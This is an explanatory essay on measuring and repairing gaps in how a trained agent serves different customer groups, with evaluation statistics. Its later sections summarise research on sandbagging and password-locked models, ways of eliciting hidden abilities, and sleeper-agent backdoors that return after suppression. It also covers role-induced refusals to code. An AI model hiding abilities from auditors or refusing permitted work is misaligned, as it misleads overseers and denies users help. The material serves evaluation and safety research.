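Robotics researchers now label individual actions. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how many steps remain before a robot completes its task. An action's advantage is how much better the next stretch of work goes than this model predicted. The researchers label an action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The robot learns from all the actions and is given the positive label when it is used. The researchers omit the label from some training examples so that the robot can also act without one.

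The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots also practised and received human corrections, so the improvement didn't come from the labels alone.

This method could recreate a gap in two ways if a company used it on support tickets. Amin and colleagues always label human corrections as positive because they assume experts make good ones. If trainees correct the agent's work for Farrow, their habits would be labelled positive too. The prediction model could also learn to predict worse results for Farrow's tickets if its input includes the customer's name, so a mediocre step would count as better than expected. Removing the name from that model's input would hold both customers' work to the same standard.

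Labels can also be wrong, or the model can ignore them. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied both problems on two robot tasks. For each task, they mixed 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that included deliberate mistakes and retries. The table shows how often each robot succeeded in 30 attempts.

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no labels | 46.7% | 6.7% |
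| All demonstrations, no labels | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels from the best earlier method, in the prompt | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| More accurate labels, in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| More accurate labels, fed into every layer that generates movement | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Without labels, the extra demonstrations made little difference. Better labels helped, and so did giving the labels a more direct influence on the robot's movements. When the label was only in the prompt, changing it had less effect on the movements the model predicted. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only 30 attempts per robot. A developer of language agents can run the same basic check by changing only the label and seeing whether the work changes.

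A label that only marks failure may add little. Ding also trained models on the failed runs after adding a note to the start of each saying that the attempt had failed. These models scored only 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than models trained on the same runs without the note.

Asking a model for better work than its training data contains can make its performance worse. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance rose with the requested reward until the request neared the highest reward in the data, then dropped sharply beyond that. This limit could differ between groups. If tickets in the logs are graded from one to five stars and none of Farrow's has five, a request for five-star work for Farrow is a combination absent from the training data. A coarse label such as "good" would be safer, as long as enough of Farrow's tickets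 have it. Leaving the label out of a request is also a risk, which was severe in the grid experiment by Yu and colleagues when every training example had a label.

### Removing names

Replacing names with surrogates is a common privacy measure, and it can also remove an identity cue. The developer has to draw a new surrogate for each trace, as Peng and colleagues do, because a permanent one would identify the person just as a name does.

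The customer's writing style may remain. Farrow's staff might write short, informal tickets and Northgate's might follow a template, and a model can use this difference to guess who is asking. Suppose the two customers send equal numbers of tickets, and that the style of a ticket points to the right customer with probability p. By the mixture formula,

remaining gap = original gap × (2p − 1)²

The factor is squared because style introduces error twice. In the logs, it is a weaker guide than the name to who did the work, and in use it sometimes points to the wrong customer. If style is right 80% of the time, a gap of 30 points, like the one between groups A and B, shrinks to 10.8. At 95%, the gap is still 24.3 points. At 60%, which is about the accuracy of the classifier by Janzen and colleagues in predicting a person's gender from real coding requests, the gap is just over one point.

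A developer can estimate p by training a classifier to guess the customer from tickets with the names removed. If the classifier does much better than chance, removing the names was not enough. It may be relying on file paths, the time of day or the kind of software the customer runs. Some of these, such as Farrow's old database, affect the right answer, so the developer can't simply delete them all.

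Rewriting the requests in a uniform style would remove more of the cue. Peng and colleagues clarify user instructions when they prepare their traces, though their aim is cleaner training data. A developer who rewrote the training requests would probably have to rewrite live requests in the same way, or the agent would receive tickets unlike those it learned from. The rewriting could also lose important details, most likely from the tickets that were hardest to understand.

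### Balancing demonstrators across groups

If each group receives the same mix of experts and novices on each kind of task, neither the group's name nor its writing style predicts the quality of the work. Balancing the data can therefore deal with cues that nobody has thought to remove. An easy way to do this is to copy each trace and put the other customer's name on the copy, but the copies keep the original writing style, so only the name is balanced. The copies also add no information about Farrow's own systems.

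New expert work for the underserved group solves both problems, but the amount needed depends on whether the developer keeps the old work. Group B has 20 expert and 80 novice traces in every 100. If the developer keeps them all, it would need to add 300 expert traces for every 100 existing ones to match group A's expert share of 80%. If experts instead redo 60 of the novices' tasks and the developer discards the novices' versions, group B reaches the same share with a fifth of the new work. The experts should redo a random selection of tasks, because if they chose the most clearly written tickets, the agent could learn to do better work for people who write clearly.

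## How evaluators can measure a gap between groups

An evaluator who reports one success rate for all users can easily miss a gap between groups. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks for 98% of users and on 50% of tasks for the other 2%. The overall rate is 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 50% = 79.4%, so a 30-point gap lowers the average by only 0.6 points.

Scores vary by more than that from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the typical level of variation, detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and by the same calculation, detecting a 0.6-point difference would take about 100. More runs won't reveal the gap if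 the benchmark's tasks don't mention a requester.

### Designing a paired test

A paired test measures the gap directly. To test the ticket agent, the evaluator would submit the same bug in the same code twice, once from Northgate and once from Farrow, and check both patches with the same hidden tests.

A difference between two single runs is weak evidence of a gap between groups. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same bug report, at a temperature of zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, and then the wording of the model's reasoning diverged slightly. In one run the model searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. If the two requests had come from different customers, the customer's name would have looked like the cause of the different results.

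Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this, because scores varied about as much at zero. Lowering it can also change how well the agent performs. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Since temperature can widen or close the gap between groups, the evaluator should use the setting that real users get.

The test also needs two controls. A version with no description of the user shows how the agent treats someone it can't identify, and a neutral description of equal length shows how much added text alone changes the results. Each control also needs repeated runs, because one lucky baseline run could explain why Gemini scored lower with every developer description in Gupta and colleagues' test.

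A neutral description can be hard to write. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, told coding models that they were various people, and included a research librarian to control for the length of the description. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of the tests with no description and 67% as the librarian. In 55 of 60 replies, it added a disclaimer, such as saying it was not a software developer. GPT-5.5's pass rate hardly changed, going from 97% to 95%. These descriptions were of the model, not the user, but a supposedly neutral description of the user could also change the results unexpectedly. The evaluator should try several neutral descriptions and check that they give similar results.

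The evaluator can also test the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference to find. For the ticket agent, this would mean running Northgate's version twice and treating the second batch as another customer's. A procedure that often reports a gap between the batches is faulty. The paper also uses positive controls, which have a known effect. Here, the evaluator could instruct the agent to do careless work for Farrow and check that the test detects it.

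### Separating refusals from wrong answers

The evaluator should record whether the agent succeeded, failed, refused or ran out of time on each run. In the librarian test, 12 of Opus's 60 replies contained no code. If all 12 scored zero, the other 48 passed about 84% of their tests, so missing code accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop from 92%.

Leaving out refusals can hide a gap or even reverse it. Suppose the agent tries to fix 100 bugs for Northgate and fixes 80. For Farrow it fixes the same 80, but refuses 10 of the bugs that it tried and failed to fix for Northgate. Its success rate on the bugs it attempts is 80% for Northgate and 89% for Farrow, although Farrow got no extra fixes. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing success only on tasks that the agent attempted for both customers, and reporting the refusal rates separately.

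### How many tasks the test needs

Evaluators usually plan for 5% significance and 80% power. This means that the test reports a gap 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real gap of the chosen size 80% of the time. If the two groups have separate tasks, the number of tasks per group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and δ is the difference between them. The 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the values from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. To tell 80% from 75%, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 tasks per group.

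In a paired test, the number depends on how often the two versions of a task have different results. If that share is d, the number of pairs is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the two customers' results differ on 10% of tasks, a 5-point gap means that Northgate alone gets a fix on 7.5% and Farrow alone on 2.5%. The evaluator needs about 310 pairs to detect it. Pairing helps because most of a task's difficulty is the same for both customers and cancels out. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on 35% of tasks and the evaluator would need 1,090 pairs.

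The next table assumes that Farrow alone gets a fix on 2.5% of tasks, whatever the size of the gap.

| Success rates | Separate tasks, per group | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 23 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 110 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 310 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,510 | 1,370 |

Small tests can miss very large gaps. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) compared three kinds of simulated user on the same 11 coding tasks and found similar success rates. With only 11 tasks, a difference between two kinds of user would be significant at the 5% level only if one kind did better on at least six tasks and worse on none, which is a gap of about 55 percentage points.

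Running each task several times helps, but less than adding tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true gap varies from task to task, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much results vary between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs of each version. Extra runs reduce only the effect of variation between runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using the same amount of computing to run 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2.

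Good tasks are often scarce, however, and repeated runs are then worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually matters more than variation between questions once the comparison is paired. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a coding test, two typical models must score about 11 points apart for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. A single model tested under two customer names is probably a more closely matched pair than two different models, so averaging should help at least as much.

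### Why repeated runs don't count as separate tasks

Running 31 bugs ten times for each customer gives 310 pairs of runs, but this is not the same as testing 310 bugs. If the agent always handles a given bug the same way, the repeats add no information. An evaluator who counted them as independent would then understate the margin of error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Miller found an error almost that large in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where the correct margin was 3.05 times the naive one.

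The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task for each customer, then compare those averages across tasks. The same applies to paraphrases of one request. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

Using a model to grade the results also adds uncertainty, because another model or a reworded grading prompt might give different scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary margins of error were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored these choices. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this error. For code, hidden tests avoid the problem if they cover what the user needs.

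### False alarms

An evaluator who tests many descriptions will probably find some gaps that are due to chance. With 120 comparisons at the 5% level, about six will look significant even if the agent treats everyone alike. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one such false result is 99.8%. CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek used 121 versions of the instructions, so it could have made about 120 comparisons with the version that named no client.

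The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, each result needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real gap) of at most 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next smallest with 0.05/119 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of reporting even one false gap to 5%.

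The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of reported gaps that are false, which suits a search for problems to investigate further. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/120, and reports every gap up to that point. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0011, and the rest are large. Holm's method, which suits a public accusation, reports only the first gap, because 0.0006 is above 0.05/119. Benjamini–Hochberg reports all three, because 0.0011 is below 3 × 0.05/120.

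The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including the uninteresting ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects across all pairwise comparisons before it shows any result as significant. Correcting for many comparisons also requires more data. With the Bonferroni threshold for 120 comparisons, the earlier example would need about 745 pairs instead of 310. Evaluators can often use less data by choosing a few groups in advance, or by screening many groups on one set of tasks and retesting the worst on new ones.

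### When the groups have different tasks

A benchmark can report results by type of user without measuring a gap between groups. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 coding tasks, each for a simulated user with a particular role. To pass, an agent had to solve the task and meet the user's extra requirements, such as explaining the fix or listing every changed file. GPT-6 Luna passed 3 of 4 tasks for founders and 2 of 20 for students.

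Founders and students had different tasks, so these figures don't show that the model works better for founders. Wang and colleagues say this too, and add that several of the groups are small. Nine of the students' tasks, and none of the founders', came from two collections on which the model passed only 2 of 51 tasks overall. If success depended only on which collection a task came from, the model would pass about 33% of founders' tasks and 21% of students'. Founders and students also had different extra requirements, so the remaining difference could reflect those requirements, the individual tasks or chance.

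The paper also reports that GPT-6 Luna passed 19% of the tasks with the user's role, extra requirements and related checks, and 45% without them. The screening process was meant to find tasks that this model could solve in their original form but failed with the added user, so the difference is probably larger than it would be on randomly chosen tasks.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a paired test. They gave nine models the same 74 computer tasks, such as booking a stay or comparing products online. Four simulated users asked for each task in their own words, and a fifth version used the original instruction. On average, the models met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instruction, 50.4% for simulated domain experts and 40.2% for simulated older adults.

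But the requests differed in content as well as style. The simulated users could leave out requirements or add new ones, so an older adult's request might have been harder to fulfil whoever sent it. Success was also judged against the original instruction. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, for example so that the user could approve an offer before the agent sent it. To isolate the effect of style, an evaluator would need to check that every version of a request states the same requirements and asks for the same approvals.

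### Using real sessions

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from 89 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Language models extract from each recording what the user wanted, what work they would accept and what led them to raise each request. After each turn by the agent being tested, the simulator determines which requests now apply, then writes the next message in the user's style, using a profile of features such as length, punctuation and formality. An evaluator can't simply resend the recorded messages, because a complaint about saving a change too early makes no sense if the new agent hasn't saved anything.

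In replays of 58 sessions, the best model depended on how users asked. On the 26 sessions that opened with a detailed request, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third. On the 32 sessions with a brief opening, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first and GPT-6 Sol ranked third. The score combined the share of the user's goals the agent met and the number of messages it needed from the user.

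The difference between the detailed and brief sessions isn't a group gap either, because the sessions involved different work. But Kim and colleagues store a user's style separately from the user's goals, so an evaluator could extend the paper by replaying the same session in several users' styles, as a paired test with a natural cue.

The simulations are imperfect. In about half of the replays in one test, the simulated user asked at least once for work the real user never requested. When 16 developers reviewed simulations of themselves, they said 49% of the messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. The recordings also came from people who chose to publish their sessions, many of them early adopters working on open-source code, so the data may leave out the groups that get the worst service.

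### Why a stated biography can mislead

A biography is easy to add to a prompt, but it may exaggerate the gap between groups that ordinary users experience. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of revealing a user's age, gender or race to seven models. The groups' results differed significantly in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute when the user stated the attribute in the message, in 9 with real chat histories, and in 1 with a name in the system prompt. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to tailor the answer, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question.

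A test that uses biographies can also miss effects that natural cues have. Chat histories made a difference in 9 combinations, and another cue produced the same pattern in only 2 of them. Some of the histories' effect may have come from their subject matter, which Weeber and colleagues did not control.

The direction of a gap can also depend on the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* examined nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least two cues for race clearly produced gaps in opposite directions. Testing with a single cue would have given a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time.

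Writing style can change a model's answers even when the model can't tell which group the user belongs to. When asked to guess users' race, OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from African American English. Yet the dialect changed OLMo-2's answers more than it changed those of either of the other two models. The paper recommends testing several realistic cues, reporting each one separately, and checking what else each cue changes, such as reading level.

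For an agent trained on company logs, the cues that appear in those logs matter most. Farrow's tickets contain its name, email domain and staff's writing style, but probably no biography. The evaluator should reproduce the format of a live ticket and change the name first, then rewrite the same facts in each customer's usual style. Testing every combination of name and style would show whether the agent responds to the name, the style or both.

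### Searching for cues nobody thought of

An evaluator can only pair requests on a cue they have thought of. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that it is often hard to know in advance which groups of data matter. Researchers call the automatic search for such groups slice discovery. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to find groups of related errors when people have labelled only a few examples. For support tickets, a search might cover the time of day, the length of the message or whether it opens with a greeting.

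Searching many properties creates the same risk of false alarms as testing many descriptions. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) address this in *Measurement Under Selection* with decoys, which are copies of real properties with their yes/no labels shuffled among the examples. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 properties and 200 decoys, and 4 properties and 5 decoys show a difference in error rate above some threshold. At the decoys' rate, we would expect about one real property to pass by chance (5 × 40/200), so roughly a quarter of the four findings may be false. The evaluator raises the threshold until this estimated share is at most 10%, then checks the remaining properties on unused examples.

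Standard methods did at least as well as the decoy method. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit and the same final check found the same six patterns in a test with built-in difficulties. In simulations with no real patterns, the decoy method confirmed one up to 8.5% of the time, compared with at most 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Failing to find a gap is weak evidence that none exists. With 115 to 160 examples, the decoy method detected a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Its detection rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points, depending on the test.

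This kind of search also doesn't show whether the model serves a group badly or the group has harder tasks. If the model fails more often on tickets sent at night, the customers who send them may be reporting harder bugs. Before concluding that the model serves these customers worse, the evaluator should send it the same bug with a daytime and a night-time timestamp.

### Checking the training logs

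A developer with the training logs can look for the cause directly by counting how often each worker handled each customer's tickets and comparing customers within each kind of task.

The share of each customer's work that seniors do can be misleading on its own. Seniors may do more of Northgate's work only because Northgate reports more hard bugs, which is harmless if the agent can judge difficulty. Equal shares can also hide a gap. Suppose both customers send equal numbers of hard and easy bugs, and seniors do half of each customer's work but take Northgate's hard bugs and Farrow's easy ones. The agent could then learn to do worse work on Farrow's hard bugs.

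The developer can also use these counts to forecast the gap. They apply the mixture formula to each kind of task, then average the results over the tasks in the planned test. The forecast assumes that the agent copies the logs accurately and samples its answers. If nobody has graded the workers, the developer could estimate their skill from later outcomes, separately for each kind of task.

The developer can also use logs to find cues other than the customer's name. It could train one classifier to predict which worker handled a ticket from the technical details alone, and another to predict this from the full text. If the second is more accurate, something else in the ticket predicts the worker. The developer could then remove greetings, signatures, timestamps and other features one at a time to see which ones help the prediction, and the evaluator could use those in a paired test.

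Among hundreds of customers, some will have an unusual mix of workers by chance. Shuffling the workers among tickets of the same kind shows how uneven the mix could become if assignments followed no pattern. A chance imbalance can still teach the agent a false connection, because the agent learns from the actual logs. The developer can use the shuffle to judge whether the firm's way of assigning work needs to change, but still needs a paired test to find out whether the agent learned the connection.

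## Telling a missing ability from one the model does not show

When a paired test finds that an agent fixes the same bugs more often for Northgate than for Farrow, the evaluator knows that the agent can fix them. Without such a comparison, a low score could mean either that the agent lacks the ability or that it has the ability and does not show it. The evaluator may be unable to make the comparison because Farrow's old database causes bugs that Northgate never reports, or because the cue is a writing style that nobody can swap cleanly. An auditor checking for a dangerous ability may not know which kind of user would bring it out.

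A developer may need a lot of new expert work to teach an agent a missing ability, but a few good examples may be enough to bring out one it already has. The difference also affects safety decisions. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any agent that succeeds on more than 70% of a set of hacking tasks in an audit. An agent that succeeds on 54% for the auditor and 86% for some other users would get no safeguards.

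The simplest check is to have the agent attempt the same bug many times. If it imitates the ticket logs and samples its answers, it works like a senior on about one in ten of Farrow's tickets, so there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of 20 attempts follows a senior's method. Repeated attempts won't help if the agent always takes the most likely action, because they will all be much the same.

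### Models that need a password

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately built models with a hidden ability, so they knew it was there. They trained the models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a set phrase, the password, and a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples.

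The models wrote code, solved maths problems, explained what was wrong with faulty code and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The password served the same purpose as the customer's name in the ticket logs, except that it was perfectly reliable.

On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a whole written answer gives the model more information than a letter and is harder to memorise.

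The model's explanations of faulty code improved quickly but never became as good as those it gave with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Demonstrations from the strong model it had originally imitated worked much better. An evaluator who uses demonstrations from an unfamiliar source could therefore underestimate what an agent can do.

Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' hidden ability. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a model of middling skill, the locked models did better than it did but often stayed well below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for safety testing if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations.

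The recovery usually extended beyond the problems in the demonstrations. Good answers in one area of maths restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the recovery varied by subject.

The experiment that came closest to testing an identity cue used language and notation instead of a password. The model learned to give strong solutions to maths problems in English and weak solutions to problems in Spanish with plain-text formulas. It saw no strong Spanish solutions during this training, but later training on a few was enough to recover good performance in Spanish.

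Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can supply good demonstrations but someone can grade the answers. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faults. It worked less well on maths, where the weak model was so poor that the model imitating it rarely produced a right answer to learn from.

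The ticket agent already fixes 54% of Farrow's bugs, so it would have many successes to learn from. Suppose the agent repeatedly retrains on its own successful attempts at Farrow's tickets and learns to copy them perfectly. Seniors' methods work 90% of the time and trainees' methods work 50% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds that the agent works like a senior by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The agent's success rate on Farrow's tickets would rise to 72% after four rounds and 87% after eight.

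Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are less informative about accidental failures, where the good answer may be less prominent in the model than it was in theirs. Recovery also depends on how the model learned the weak behaviour. In a toy task, it took two to four times as much data when models had learned to depend on the password from the start of training rather than through fine-tuning.

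### Training on poor examples and adding noise

Even poor examples can bring out a hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models for many passes over a few of the weak model's own answers, the share of correct answers rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In a follow-up, members of the same team trained a locked maths model for 200 steps on two weak answers. It then solved more problems, although it had seen no new good work.

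The same thing happened with models trained only to imitate the weak model, without any password, so imitating poor work had left at least some of their ability intact.

Part of the effect arises because some words in a weak answer happen to be what a strong model would have written, and training on them encourages strong behaviour. When the team excluded those words from training, the effect roughly halved. A commenter suggested that the model comes to treat the two memorised answers as exceptions and goes back to its older behaviour on everything else. The effect was much weaker with a different starting model, so evaluators can't rely on it. Still, it shows that an improvement after fine-tuning doesn't prove the examples were good.

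Another method, which needs no examples, is to add random noise to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers hope to disrupt whatever holds back the model's performance before the noise damages the ability itself. In early experiments, noise sometimes raised the scores of models that researchers had told or trained to underperform, and they proposed adding noise as a reliable way to detect such models.

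Later tests of noise were less encouraging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, divided each model's best score with noise added by its normal score. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the model was hiding an ability and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't, but it varied so much in both cases that a rise in score could not reliably tell them apart. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that noise failed on all eleven password-locked models they tested.

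### How well fine-tuning works on newer models

Fine-tuning has worked better. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and the other had to identify those models. The second team classified only one of the five correctly before it was allowed to train the models, and two afterwards.

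A single correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every underperforming model, though the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. But ordinary models sometimes improved too, which made it harder to tell the two apart. One ordinary model gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

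The size of the improvement can also mislead. One model underperformed only on a hacking test. The password raised its score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so an evaluator who treated the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated what the model was holding back. Unlike in the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, demonstrations of other tasks barely helped this model, so a developer's demonstrations should include the kinds of ticket on which the gap appears.

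Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked on all eleven of their models, which had 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They matched its results without changing the weights. They compared a model's internal activity when it performed well and badly, found a direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to the value it had when the model performed well. This recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance. In one model, accuracy hardly changed until the value had moved about 60% of the way, then rose sharply.

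Two to five matched pairs of prompts were enough to find the direction. An evaluator of the ticket agent already has such pairs, because the same ticket can carry either customer's name. However, an agent trained on mixed records may shift gradually between seniors' and trainees' habits, with no sharp threshold. The method also recovered only 44% of the lost performance in a locked Gemma model from an earlier benchmark, and it failed on models with a stronger kind of lock that redirects their internal activity.

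Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, report worse results for fine-tuning than Le and colleagues did. On password-locked Mistral models, fine-tuning recovered little, and its results varied widely between runs. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better. Some of the disagreement may be because they took their locked models from an earlier benchmark, while Le and colleagues trained most of their own. An evaluator should therefore try more than one method, and repeat the training, before concluding that an ability is missing.

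Password-locked models may also be easier to repair than models that underperform for other reasons. In experiments with Qwen3-32B, researchers found that including a password made the hidden ability easier to recover. They think this is probably because the password examples keep good work prominent in the model. Northgate's tickets could have the same effect on the ticket agent, since they give it thousands of examples of careful debugging. If a firm served nearly all its customers badly, its agent might be harder to repair.

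### When the cue describes the model

Before retraining, the evaluator should check whether the cue describes the user or the model. If the cue gives the model a role, removing it may be enough to fix the problem.

In the librarian study by Salomon and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's score on 12 coding tasks fell from 0.92 without a role to 0.67 when it played a librarian. Opus did well without the role, so this is an example of an ability the model has but does not always show. The study also tried two software-engineer roles, for 480 replies in all. In one librarian reply that contained no code, Opus used the librarian's name and wrote, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea".

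The 55 replies in which Opus said it was not a programmer averaged 0.65, and the other five averaged 0.87. This suggests that most of the loss came from staying in character, though five replies is a very small sample. Salomon and colleagues defined these categories after reading the replies. When they allowed for having only 12 tasks, the apparent difference between Opus and GPT-5.5 in how roles affected correctness also became uncertain.

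A flattering role does not reliably bring out an ability either. Opus scored 0.87 and 0.90 as the two engineers, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with no role, although a score that high leaves little room for improvement.

None of this shows how Opus treats a librarian who asks for code. To find out, the evaluator could give the model the same biography twice, once as a description of the user and once as a role to play. If only the role lowers the score, there is no gap between user groups to repair. If both lower it, the model may be mistaking the user's biography for its own role, as Claude 3 Opus seemed to do when it answered as one of "us country folk".

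### Testing whether a group gap can be repaired

The experiments on password-locked models suggest a test for a gap between groups. The developer takes a few good traces, gives them Farrow's name, email domain and writing style, and briefly fine-tunes a copy of the agent on them. The evaluator then retests every group, not only Farrow, on bugs that were not in those traces, because the training might have improved the agent's work for everyone.

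The table shows some possible results for an agent that started at 86% for Northgate and 54% for Farrow.

| Northgate afterwards | Farrow afterwards | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 85% | The agent had the ability and did not show it to Farrow |
| 93% | 77% | A general improvement could explain the whole change |
| 86% | 55% | The ability is missing, or the training failed to bring it out |
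| 70% | 70% | The agent relies less on the name but does no better work overall |

If the training prevented half of all failures, whoever was asking, it would produce exactly the figures in the second row. Farrow would gain 23 points and Northgate only seven, because the agent started with far more failures on Farrow's tickets, and the gap would halve from 32 points to 16.

Two more copies of the agent can help explain such a result. One trains on the same good traces under Northgate's name. If this copy's work for Farrow improves just as much, the repair didn't depend on Farrow's cue. The other trains for equally long on a few of Farrow's ordinary traces, to show how much of the gain comes from the training itself rather than the quality of the examples.

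The results from before the training can help the evaluator judge whether the agent learned something new or began to use an ability it already had, which these copies can't show. If the agent fixed a bug in most runs under Northgate's name and few under Farrow's, it could already fix that bug. If it failed under both names and succeeds now, it may have learned how from the new traces.

The number of traces needed is another clue. The developer can train separate copies of the model on one, four, 16 and 64 traces. A large jump in performance after one or four suggests that the model already had the ability, while a steady climb looks more like learning. The MMLU results are a reason for caution, since those models needed hundreds of examples to show knowledge they already had.

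If Farrow's score doesn't change, the evaluator should check the bugs one by one. If the agent fixes a bug when the ticket carries Northgate's name, it has the ability and the training failed. If it fails under every name, even after reinforcement learning and training on good traces from several sources, the ability is probably missing. This could well be true of bugs in Farrow's old database, and the developer would then need experts to produce new work on that database.

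The evaluator also has to test the model with other customers' names. A repair that uses only Farrow's name might leave a third customer with the same poor service, since the logs may connect many names with trainees. But the repair might help those customers too, since recovery often spread from one password to another in the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues.

The evaluator should report how they obtained each score, including the name on the ticket and any extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without these details, a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by the evaluator METR in which, on certain agent tasks, changing the method of bringing out an ability affected the results much more than changing the model version.

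A repaired gap can also come back. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes models trained to misbehave when a particular cue appears. Teaching some of them to talk like a pirate stopped the misbehaviour, but it returned when the researchers tried to make the models stop talking like pirates. The pirate training had apparently suppressed the response to the cue without removing it. A developer who closes Farrow's gap with a few traces should therefore repeat the paired test after every later round of training, including training unrelated to Farrow.
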